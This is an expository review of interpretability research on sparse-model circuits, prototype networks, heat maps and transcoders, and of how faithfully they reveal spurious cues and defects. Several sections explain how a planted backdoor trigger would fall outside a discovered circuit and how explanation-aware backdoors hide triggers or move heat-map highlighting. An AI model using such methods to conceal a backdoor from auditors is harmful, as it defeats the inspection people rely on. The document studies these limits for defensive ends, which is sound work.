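A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work in early 2026 with small models trained on simple stories. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense one, held up on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but the researcher found several signs that they didn't work like the models they came from.

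One task used prompts such as "When Rita was at the store, Alex urged", where the next word should be "her" because it refers to the first person. The search for a circuit used only prompts with one man and one woman. On these prompts, choosing the pronoun that fits the first name gives the same answer as choosing the one that does not fit the second. The two rules give opposite answers when both people have the same gender.

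The full model chose correctly for 89% of the mixed pairs and 81% of the same-gender pairs, so it must mostly have used the first name. The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero for same-gender pairs, as the second rule would, so an engineer reading one of them would learn a rule that the model does not follow.

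In a simpler pronoun task, one attention head attended strongly to the person's name in the full model but evenly to all tokens in the pruned one. The pruned head still detected the name's gender because the circuit had kept only channels that respond to names and hardly at all to other words. Some nodes also changed their meaning. One responded positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the pruned one.

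The researcher also ran the search on a nonsensical task, in which the model should continue with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right. The sensible version needed only about 10 nodes, so the two tasks differed in circuit size, but a 30-node circuit would still look small to a reader.

These experiments set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because zeroing usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher suspects that using averages would have produced more faithful circuits of around 100 nodes. The replication therefore shows that the method can mislead, but not that Gao and colleagues' published circuits are wrong.

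### How pruning can create a different computation

The search rewards correct answers and small size. It doesn't reward a circuit for reaching its answers in the way the full model does.

An invented example with three nodes shows how this can produce the wrong pronoun rule. A positive output makes "her" more likely, and a negative output makes "him" more likely. Node C's output matches the gender of the first name. Node B's output matches the gender of the second name, and node A's output is always the opposite of B's, so the two cancel. Each node's output averages zero over all prompts.

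| First name, second name | A | B | C | Full model (A + B + C) | Circuit with A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, man | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1, "her" | +1, "her" |
| Man, woman | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1, "him" | −1, "him" |
| Woman, woman | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1, "her" | −1, "him" |
| Man, man | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1, "him" | +1, "her" |

The search uses only the first two rows, where A alone is always right, so A passes the sufficiency test. It also passes the necessity test, because B and C add up to zero in both rows, so freezing A at zero and leaving them intact reduces the model to chance. Yet A has no influence on the full model's answer in any row, because B always cancels it.

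In a reply to the replication, another researcher described this kind of cancellation as a general problem. In a large network, a search can remove important nodes in combinations whose errors offset one another. The researcher suggested removing many different subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, chosen at random or by an adversary. In the example, removing C while keeping A and B would give zero and expose the false circuit. But removing A without B would also break the correct circuit, C alone. The smallest circuit that passes on the first two rows is A and C together. Stricter tests may therefore produce larger circuits, which are harder to read. Passing these tests is no guarantee either, because A and C cancel for same-gender pairs, where this circuit could do no better than chance.

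Normalisation can also make a small circuit look more powerful than it was before pruning. A transformer repeatedly rescales its numbers to a standard size. Suppose ten nodes each contribute 0.1 towards the correct answer, for a total of 1, and unrelated activity has a size of 10. After rescaling, the correct answer has a strength of 1/√(1² + 10²), or about 0.10. If pruning leaves one of the ten nodes and reduces the unrelated activity to 0.2, the strength becomes 0.1/√(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.45, so one node now produces a stronger signal than all ten did before.

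When the replicating researcher prevented this by keeping the full model's scaling factors, the circuits became much larger. On same-gender pairs, the larger model's circuits then generalised better but the smaller model's did worse, so rescaling was not the only cause.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, measured similar effects in image classifiers, even when removed nodes were frozen at their average values rather than set to zero. In a dense model, circuits trained to give the correct labels lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy when the scaling was fixed. Zhang also searched for circuits that would assign images of an unrelated class to the target class, a rule the model does not follow. The resulting circuits did this with 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19.0% of the dense model's nodes. With random labels, which follow no rule, accuracy was only 52.5%.

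Zhang proposes training each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and limiting the rescaling. Using the model's decisions would not help in the pronoun example, because the full model is right on both rows used in the search. Someone would also have to think of prompts on which the two rules give different answers and include them in the search.

Some commenters on the replication disagreed about how much a successful search proves, since earlier work had found that similar pruning could make a network with random weights perform well on image tasks. One objected that finding a useful part by chance among many random ones does not show that the parts of a trained network lack a purpose. This is true, but the possibility of chance finds also makes good performance after pruning weak evidence of what a part did before. The bracket circuit has better support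 because it predicted errors in the unpruned model. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) notes a similar, earlier concern about dense models, where even a circuit that matches the outputs perfectly can misrepresent the computation.

### Fewer connections in image models

Zhang mainly asked whether sparsity also makes image models easier to understand. Zhang removed 70% of the weights from DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained in the ordinary way, and briefly retrained the model. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 83.7% to 80.4%.

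The first version of the study, from March 2026, reported that circuits for recognising a single class had about 2.5 times fewer edges in the sparse model, but no fewer nodes. Individual neurons were no more specific to one class, and heat maps of the important pixels were no more faithful. The sparse model also did no better when Zhang used a sparse autoencoder, a second network meant to separate a model's internal numbers into individual features.

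A later version explains why counting a circuit's weights can mislead. The circuit for one class contained 22.8% of the dense model's weights. After 70% of the model's weights were removed, the circuit contained 24.2% of those that remained, or about 7.3% of the original number. It had about a third as many weights as before because the whole model did. Measured in nodes, it grew slightly, from 15.0% to 15.8% of the network. Zhang concludes that neither the number of weights nor their division into modules is evidence of simpler decisions.

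This does not refute Gao and colleagues, who kept the weights sparse during training. A model trained that way may learn to organise its computation around the few connections available, whereas DeiT-III learned with all its weights in place. Zhang proposes this explanation but did not train a sparse image model from scratch to test it.

The later version also contains good evidence for circuits. Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, then restored only those inside one class's circuit, which Zhang had found earlier in the dense model. Summed over 100 classes, this recovered 93% of the log-probability that the correct class had lost. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes recovered at most 42%. For the American alligator, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% with the weights removed and returned to 92% once the circuit was restored. Zhang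 had trained these circuits to match the model's own decisions, with limits on rescaling, so careful extraction can find parts that matter to the full model. Even then, two searches that differed only in random details produced circuits of the same size but with some different nodes.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what several weights do on one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead tried to explain single weights across all the text a model was trained on. They didn't have to choose a task in advance, which avoids one of the ways a circuit can mislead.

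They set one weight to zero and record the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes a short Python function describing when the weight matters, for example "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". They then test whether the weight's effect occurs in the places the function identifies.

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the function applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, so the function accounts for 90% of the effect. Restoring it only where the function does not apply reduces the increase to 0.0008, so 20% of the effect comes from other places. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and the function applies to at most half of the tokens.

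The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test required a reliably high average over ten further samples of text. The two story models come from the replication.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
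| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparsity helps here, and the advantage grows as the test becomes stricter. This is better evidence for sparse training than circuit size alone, because the descriptions have to hold for the unpruned model on ordinary text. But even in Gao and colleagues' model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear purpose that a short function about neighbouring tokens cannot express. The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

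Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a passing description identifies when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. Because the threshold is 0.75, the description may also leave out places that account for up to a quarter of the weight's measured effect.

Counting readable parts has an older precedent, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used the softmax linear unit to increase the share of neurons that respond to a single recognisable concept, without making their language models worse. The unit multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share, which shrinks weaker values more than stronger ones. Values of 4 and 1 become about 3.81 and 0.05, so the stronger value is about 80 times the weaker one instead of 4 times.

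The strong responses look cleaner, but the weak ones remain, and a later rescaling step could enlarge them again. The model may therefore still use features spread over many weak responses, where they are harder to notice than before. A rise in the share of readable neurons does not rule this out, because it does not measure how much of the computation happens in the unreadable ones.

### Why a trigger would fall outside the circuit

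Even a perfectly faithful circuit describes the model only on the task that researchers used to find it. A backdoor appears on other inputs.

Suppose an attacker adds a node to the quotation-mark model. The node outputs 1 when a certain comment appears in the code and 0 otherwise, and when it outputs 1, its large weight makes the model write harmful code. None of the task's prompts contain the comment, so the node outputs 0 on all of them. If the comment occurs in one training text in a million, the node's average output is also practically 0. Freezing the node at that average therefore changes almost nothing on the task, and the search removes the node because it penalizes every node kept in the circuit.

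The drawing would then show the 12 nodes that close quotation marks and no sign of the attack. It would be correct and would pass the tests of sufficiency and necessity. The stricter test, which replaces the values of irrelevant nodes with values from other texts, would almost never detect the extra node, because nearly all the values substituted for it would be 0.

Examining single weights avoids having to choose a task but still relies on a sample of text. If the sample doesn't contain the comment, removing the attacker's weight has no measurable effect, so the weight would look like one of the many whose influence is too small to distinguish from noise.

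None of the experiments described here planted a backdoor or a spurious cue in a weight-sparse language model. They show one way a defect could stay hidden, but they don't demonstrate an actual hidden defect. They also don't show how hard it would be to build a backdoor when each neuron has only a few connections.

Gao and colleagues suggest a narrower, safety-relevant use of sparse models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with connections that translate between the two models' internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. They propose training such a sparse counterpart on important behaviours such as deception. This might help researchers explain a behaviour they can already elicit, but they would still need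 texts that elicit it.

Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger would require reading the model's connections directly, with no task to narrow down which ones to examine. Sparsity makes this more realistic than in a dense network, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic about the quotation-mark circuit, whose main components have only 41 edges. They are less hopeful about the bracket circuit, whose components have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217.

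## Shortcuts that interpretable designs did expose

Interpretable designs have also exposed real flaws, mostly shortcuts, in which a model relies on a spurious cue. Nauta and colleagues found one after training PIP-Net, the prototype network whose explanation resembles a scoring sheet, on hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital group. The model detected fractures with 94.0% accuracy. Looking through its prototypes, the researchers noticed that 20 of the 42 that counted towards "fracture" appeared in only one type of view, which staff take in the emergency room for patients who cannot move. Some of these images show the edge of the bed.

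Patients who cannot move are much more likely to have a broken hip, so the view helps predict the label even if the model never finds the fracture. Earlier work had shown that networks can predict hip fractures from the circumstances of a scan, but nobody had told the researchers to look for this cue.

Nauta and colleagues then set the weights of these prototypes to zero. For about half of the images with the emergency view, the model's scores fell to zero, so it gave no diagnosis. They conclude that the model had judged these images solely by the type of view. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a prototype that responds to a real fracture seen from that angle would also appear only in that view, and disabling it would have the same effect. Testing the prototypes on emergency views of unbroken hips would help distinguish the two explanations.

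Other prototypes exposed problems in the data. In ankle X-rays, one that counted towards "fracture" responded to casts and splints, which appear in follow-up images that the hospital should have excluded. In the MURA bone X-rays, one that responded to rotated text counted towards "normal", and one that responded to metal parts led the researchers to a mislabelled image. The researchers could not tell whether an important hip prototype was a shortcut, because it marked the fracture in some images and the bone below it in others.

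### Coloured patches beside benign moles

In their skin-lesion experiment, Nauta and colleagues knew about the cue beforehand but confirmed its effect much more thoroughly. They chose the ISIC photographs because half of the benign lesions have a coloured calibration patch beside them and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are useful*, had already made masks that outline these patches and trained a network to ignore them.

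Nauta and colleagues used the masks to find 43 prototypes that responded to patches, meaning that at least 20% of the places where each prototype appeared overlapped with a patch. They then pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions and tested the model before and after setting the weights of those prototypes to zero. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Test images | Original model | Patch prototypes disabled |
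|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Malignant, no patch | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |
| Benign, no patch | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Pasting a patch onto images made the original model classify most malignant lesions as benign, and disabling the prototypes removed nearly all of this effect without retraining. A 3.6-point difference remained between malignant images with and without a patch. This could be because the patch still influences other prototypes, or just because it hides useful parts of the image.

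The benign images with patches remained easier for the model than those without. They may show more obvious moles, or they may share other traits that still identify them. The average number of prototypes in their explanations fell from 13.6 per image to 2.6.

Nauta and colleagues argue that accuracy alone would not have revealed the shortcut. This is true on the original test set, but pasting patches into images would reveal it in any classifier. PIP-Net's advantage was that the researchers could switch off the units responsible. They add that a person could have found those units without masks, since only 119 prototypes affected the diagnosis, though in this experiment they used masks to find them.

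Training a network to ignore a known cue also leaves unknown ones in place. Rieger and colleagues noticed that photographs of malignant lesions more often include a ruler. Both of their networks had learned this association, including the one they had trained to ignore the patches.

### Shortcuts in a sparse head

Wong and colleagues kept the encoder of an ordinary network and replaced only its head with a sparse one. They fitted the new head by minimising

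prediction error + λ × [(1 − α)/2 × sum of squared weights + α × sum of absolute weights]

Penalizing the sum of absolute weights pushes many weights to exactly zero, and λ sets how strongly. On ImageNet, this left 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features for each class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

A short list of features is useful only if the model depends on it. With only the ten largest weights for each class, the sparse head reached 69.8% accuracy, and without them it fell to 10.8%. The ordinary head reached 58.5% with only its ten largest weights and 55.2% without them. Someone who read only the ordinary head's top ten features would miss much of what that head could use.

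Wong and colleagues found a shortcut in a language model that detects toxic comments. Developers had trained it to correct an earlier model, which they knew treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues gave both models sparse heads and drew a word cloud for each feature, showing the words that activated it most. In the corrected model, identity words no longer counted as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words in the clouds for features that indicated a harmless comment.

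To confirm this, the researchers added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the model had classified correctly. The model with the sparse head then labeled 74.4% of them harmless, and the corrected model with its original head did the same for 62.2%. The sparse head had led the researchers to a flaw in the ordinary network that inspecting the original head had not revealed.

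For images, the researchers asked crowd workers to describe the features. Each worker saw photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, because photographs from a single class would have had too much else in common. The workers described any shared pattern and said whether it belonged to the objects or to their surroundings. Workers identified patterns in 20% more cases with the sparse head. The cues they found included chain-link fences for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When the researchers edited fences or water into other photographs, the model's prediction changed to the associated class.

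Sparsity also helped explain individual mistakes. For more than 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet, setting one feature to zero corrected the prediction. Workers who were shown a picture of what activated that feature said it matched the misclassified photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature.

These results depend on post hoc analysis as well as the design. The sparse head shows which features matter, but the word clouds come from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around an input to estimate which parts of the input matter. The image features were also hard to interpret in standard networks, so the researchers mainly illustrated them with networks trained on adversarial images.

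### Training a model to avoid a marked prototype

Disabling a unit does not stop a model from relearning the same cue if training continues. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, which is designed to prevent this in ProtoPNet.

The user sees each prototype together with the training images that it matches most strongly. If a match seems to rest on a spurious cue, such as a patch of sky, the user marks it. The software cuts out the region that contains 95% of the prototype's response and adds it to a list of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all. Further training then includes the penalty

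average over classes of the highest similarity between the class's prototypes and its forbidden patches

The similarity measure is ProtoPNet's, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). If ε is 0.0001, a prototype identical to a forbidden patch adds 9.2 to the sum over classes, while one at a squared distance of 1 adds 0.69. Another term rewards prototypes for staying close to patches that the user has approved. The user inspects the new prototypes and repeats the process until none looks wrong.

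Bontempelli and colleagues first planted a coloured square in the training photographs of three of five bird species, using a different colour for each. The test photographs had no squares, and ProtoPNet did badly on them. Given one example of each square, ProtoPDebug matched a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. A rival method, IAIA-BL, did not reach that level even with the relevant pixels outlined in every training image. However, ProtoPDebug sometimes used water as a cue instead, which the researchers had not forbidden.

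The same thing happened with natural backgrounds. The researchers tested five species whose classification depended especially strongly on the background. After the user forbade tree branches for one species, the model started relying on a chain instead. The user accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of corrections. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of the prototypes' response that fell on the bird rose from about 0.7 to 0.88.

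Earlier work had already found that models detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from annotations and other traces of how the images were made. On this task, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The improvement is large, but 0.54 is not necessarily a good score. If it is for the COVID class, a model that called all 1,744 test images positive would get 0.51.

ProtoPDebug relies on the fact that a cue can affect ProtoPNet's output only through the prototypes. The architecture guarantees this, but not that a user can see the cue in the prototypes. In Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment, for example, a user would have seen no cue to mark.

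### Why removing a concept may not be enough

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) compared several ways of using such feedback. Six computer science graduate students looked for spurious concepts in PIP-Net and in a post hoc CBM that scores named concepts using CLIP. In one task, the models distinguished waterbirds from landbirds in a dataset where waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. In the other, they distinguished cats from dogs, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the cue.

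The simplest correction was to remove the marked concepts. The researchers also tried retraining on the same data after the removal, and proposed a more elaborate method, CBDebug. It uses the scores of the marked concepts to estimate which training images contain the cue, then gives more weight to images that go against the usual association.

Suppose there are 50 waterbirds, 45 over water and 5 over land, and 50 landbirds with the opposite split. Shuffling the labels would produce about 25 of each combination. CBDebug trains a classifier to estimate the probability η that an example came from the shuffled data, and weights the example by η/(1 − η). For a waterbird over land, η is 25/(25 + 5), or 0.83, so its weight is 5. For a waterbird over water, the weight is 0.56. Each combination of bird and background then has a total weight of 25, so the background no longer helps predict the bird.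 CBDebug also adds pictures of the unwanted concepts to some low-weight images without changing their labels.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds over land, where a shortcut does the most damage.

| Model and task | Original | Removal | Removal and retraining | ProtoPDebug | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
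| Post hoc CBM, birds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | – | 51.9 |
| Post hoc CBM, cats and dogs | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | – | 89.3 |

Removal helped PIP-Net slightly and made the CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the CBM, with only 10 to 30 concepts, had used background concepts in place of useful ones and so had little left to rely on. After users removed concepts such as "beach", "harbor" and "lake", ordinary retraining led the CBM to adopt other background cues, "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. ProtoPDebug did not improve on the original PIP-Net in either task.

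CBDebug did better in all four cases, but its results for the CBM on birds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Those results also show why an explanation that looks correct is weak evidence of a repair. After retraining, the five most important concepts for each type of bird described only the birds, yet accuracy was 73.6% on average and 51.9% in the worst group. The retraining had not changed the encoder, so a score for "orange wings" could still depend on the background.

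### What made the cues visible

The calibration patches and the emergency view were common in the training images, so the software had many examples of them to display. A cue that appears in half of the benign photographs can easily fill all ten places in a PIP-Net prototype's display, but the trigger that Baniecki and Biecek planted would never appear in clean images.

The cues were also easy to recognise, because a coloured square looks nothing like a bird and a splint looks nothing like a bone. Texture is harder to judge from a picture, because any patch that shows a texture also shows a shape and a colour. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija and Hoemann (2026) train a prototype network with a penalty on local texture and report that the network performs better when texture and shape conflict. With this method, nobody has to recognise the cue in an explanation, but the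 designers have to suspect texture in advance.

Users could remove a cue most easily when it had its own unit. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, Guo and colleagues (2025) added patches to bird photographs and chose a ProtoPNet that seemed especially likely to have learned them. They counted 27 of 1,509 prototypes as clearly affected because the displayed region and three nearest training patches all showed the added patch. A prototype that responded partly to a wing and partly to the added patch would not have met this standard. In the CBM that Enouen and Galhotra tested, the backgrounds had their own units because the researchers had included words such as "beach" and "lake" in the list of possible concepts. They had also told the students what a shortcut was and asked them to find some.

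Even when a cue is visible, someone must decide whether it is spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in collecting the data. The calibration patches are of the second kind, and no doctor would want a diagnosis to depend on them. But immobility is associated with hip fractures, so a hospital might accept it as evidence in one setting and reject it in another. PIP-Net's prototypes let the researchers make that choice. The model had not been trained to conceal the cue, whereas Baniecki and Biecek trained a model to conceal their trigger.

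## How the same kinds of defect fare under analysis of ordinary networks

When a flaw goes unnoticed in a concept bottleneck model or a prototype network, an ordinary network is the better choice only if someone analysing one with the same flaw would have found it. Researchers have tested this most directly for spurious cues.

### Cues planted in ordinary networks

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained ordinary networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds. To make the networks rely on a chosen cue, the researchers added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class only.

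To confirm that a model used the cue, the researchers added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three cues.

They then tested heat maps from four methods, as well as two other kinds of post hoc explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV estimates how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

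Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar two heat maps look, on a scale where 1 means identical. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
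| Normal model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row represents a user who suspects the tag and examines tagged images. The maps mark the tag, but the second row shows that they also partly mark it for a model that ignores the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps resembled a map of the tag more closely for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71), so a user could have blamed the wrong model.

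The third row represents an engineer who does not know about the tag and sees explanations only for images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer. This does not follow from the numbers alone, because three of the four values indicate weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the maps of the two models did differ. However, the maps of two normal models might differ just as much, and none of the researchers' measures compares two normal models.

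The researchers struggled to detect the blurred background from the heat maps, even when they knew to look for it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it missed the blur. When they supplied only medically relevant concepts, TCAV could not distinguish a spurious model from a normal one. It did raise fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. In the unwarned group, the median rating for the spurious model was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the three explanations, so the explanations made people somewhat more cautious but not enough to reject the model. With influence functions, the normal model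 also got a 3, so people's caution was not specific to the spurious model. In the warned group, only the people using TCAV rejected the spurious model, with a median rating of 2.

These results are weaker evidence for transparent designs than they might seem. Nauta and colleagues noticed the emergency-room view in PIP-Net's prototypes without being warned about it, but the software was showing them training images in which that view was common. An engineer with an ordinary network and its training data could also request heat maps for images that contain the cue, but Adebayo and colleagues' test for unknown cues does not allow this.

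### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity measures cannot distinguish good explanations from useless ones. They made ideal heat maps, which mark a planted stripe when the model relies on it, and others of random noise. The measure for unknown cues gave nearly the same score to the ideal maps (0.991) and the noise (0.996).

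They propose replacing the user with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind had produced them. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would give 0.5. The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two artificial datasets of simple shapes.

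| Images | Cue | Heat maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

Every score is above chance, so the explanations contain information about whether a model relies on a cue. On 3dshapes, heat maps identified the spurious models at least 98% of the time, even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes it had never accompanied. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see no obvious sign of the cue in those maps.

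This result is odd because a correct explanation for such images should look the same for both kinds of model. With the ideal heat maps, the classifier did no better than chance on these images (0.492), so the real maps must contain traces of how training had changed the model in general, as well as the reasons for the prediction.

The classifier also had an advantage that no auditor would have with an unknown cue, because it learned from 140 labelled models, half of which relied on the cue it had to detect. Someone who knew the cue well enough to train those models could instead add it to some images and see whether the predictions changed. Still, the scores show that part of the problem is how people read the display. A better display or an automated reader might recover some of what people miss, but Cardozo and colleagues did not test an automated reader on cues that were absent from its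 training.

### Heat maps that conceal a trigger

The PIP-Net backdoor has a counterpart in ordinary networks. In *Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) trained image classifiers so that a trigger changes both the prediction and the heat map. As with PIP-Net, the explanation can hide the trigger or act as a red herring. The attack works on gradient-based heat maps and on maps that trace a prediction back through the network layer by layer. Noppel and colleagues also used a red herring against a malware detector.

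An attacker may even have more freedom with an ordinary network than with PIP-Net, because attacking PIP-Net requires changing the scores it displays, whereas a heat map plays no part in the prediction. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, have the same value in every image. The scores x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ are then always equal, but a gradient map gives the pixels weights of 1 and 1 for the first score and 0 and 2 for the second. An attacker could replace the first score with the second and move the highlighting without changing any prediction.

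The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a variant by Viering and colleagues that uses the trigger in reverse. They altered a network's weights so that its Grad-CAM heat maps were misleading, and proposed a trigger that would bring back the original maps so that whoever altered the network could still see them.

These attacks show that replacing PIP-Net with an ordinary network and a heat map would not protect a hospital from a supplier who controls the training. They do not show which model is harder to disguise. The success rates would not be comparable even on the same images, because the attack on PIP-Net tried to control the explanations for more classes.

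### Circuits that leave out a step

Heat maps reveal little about how a network computes its answer. More ambitious methods are meant to reconstruct the computation, but they can produce a different one, as can pruning a sparse language model.

One method for analyzing ordinary networks uses transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the output of a layer of neurons using only a few active features at a time. Researchers replace the original layers with transcoders and trace the connections between features. In a per-layer transcoder, each feature contributes only to the output of its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, it can also contribute directly to every later layer, so a feature that persists through ten layers needs to appear only once.

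*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests this on a small network built by hand, so that its real computation is known. The inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and the network has to decide whether a differs from b and c differs from d:

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The first layer has four neurons, where ReLU replaces negative values with 0:

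e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer's one neuron computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if the values differ within both pairs and 0 otherwise. The network therefore needs two steps, and removing the second neuron makes its output wrong.

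The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer. The eight features it had learned in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and the other four responded to equal pairs. An engineer reading this circuit would conclude that the network goes from the inputs to the answer in one step, whereas a per-layer transcoder kept both steps.

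Inputs other than 1 and −1 could expose the difference. If a is 3, b is −1 and c equals d, the original network computes e = 3 and outputs 2, although c and d don't differ. The lookup table's training didn't cover such inputs, so there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistake.

This happens because the training objective rewards accurate outputs and few active features, but not keeping the intermediate steps. Once a feature is active in the first layer, writing to later layers adds little to the penalty on active features. In one common version, the penalty for a feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers is √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2, while the penalty for four separate features would be 4.

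The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Google's Gemma 2, the cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all the contributions to the predicted word to the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders attributed them about equally to all layers.

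The two methods also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes a standard software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer circuit suggested that the model had memorised the phrase. The per-layer circuit included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, as well as some memorisation. When the researchers weakened those general features, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell", and the same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had made up. This supports the per-layer explanation, but nobody knows Gemma's real computation, and the researchers concede that the cross-layer circuit could be right in this case.

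Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies fully to transcoders, because a transcoder can match all of a layer's outputs and still describe a different computation from the one the layer performs. A circuit in a weight-sparse model at least consists of that model's own weights.

A single feature can also be hard to name when two concepts occur together in the data. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine "el" in Spanish. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to either. Only text that separates the two can settle whether the model is biased. They also cite a case in which researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over to ordinary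 web text. The same ambiguity made "yellow beak" indistinguishable from "water" in a concept bottleneck model. Features in an ordinary network don't come with potentially misleading names, but researchers still have to name them.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

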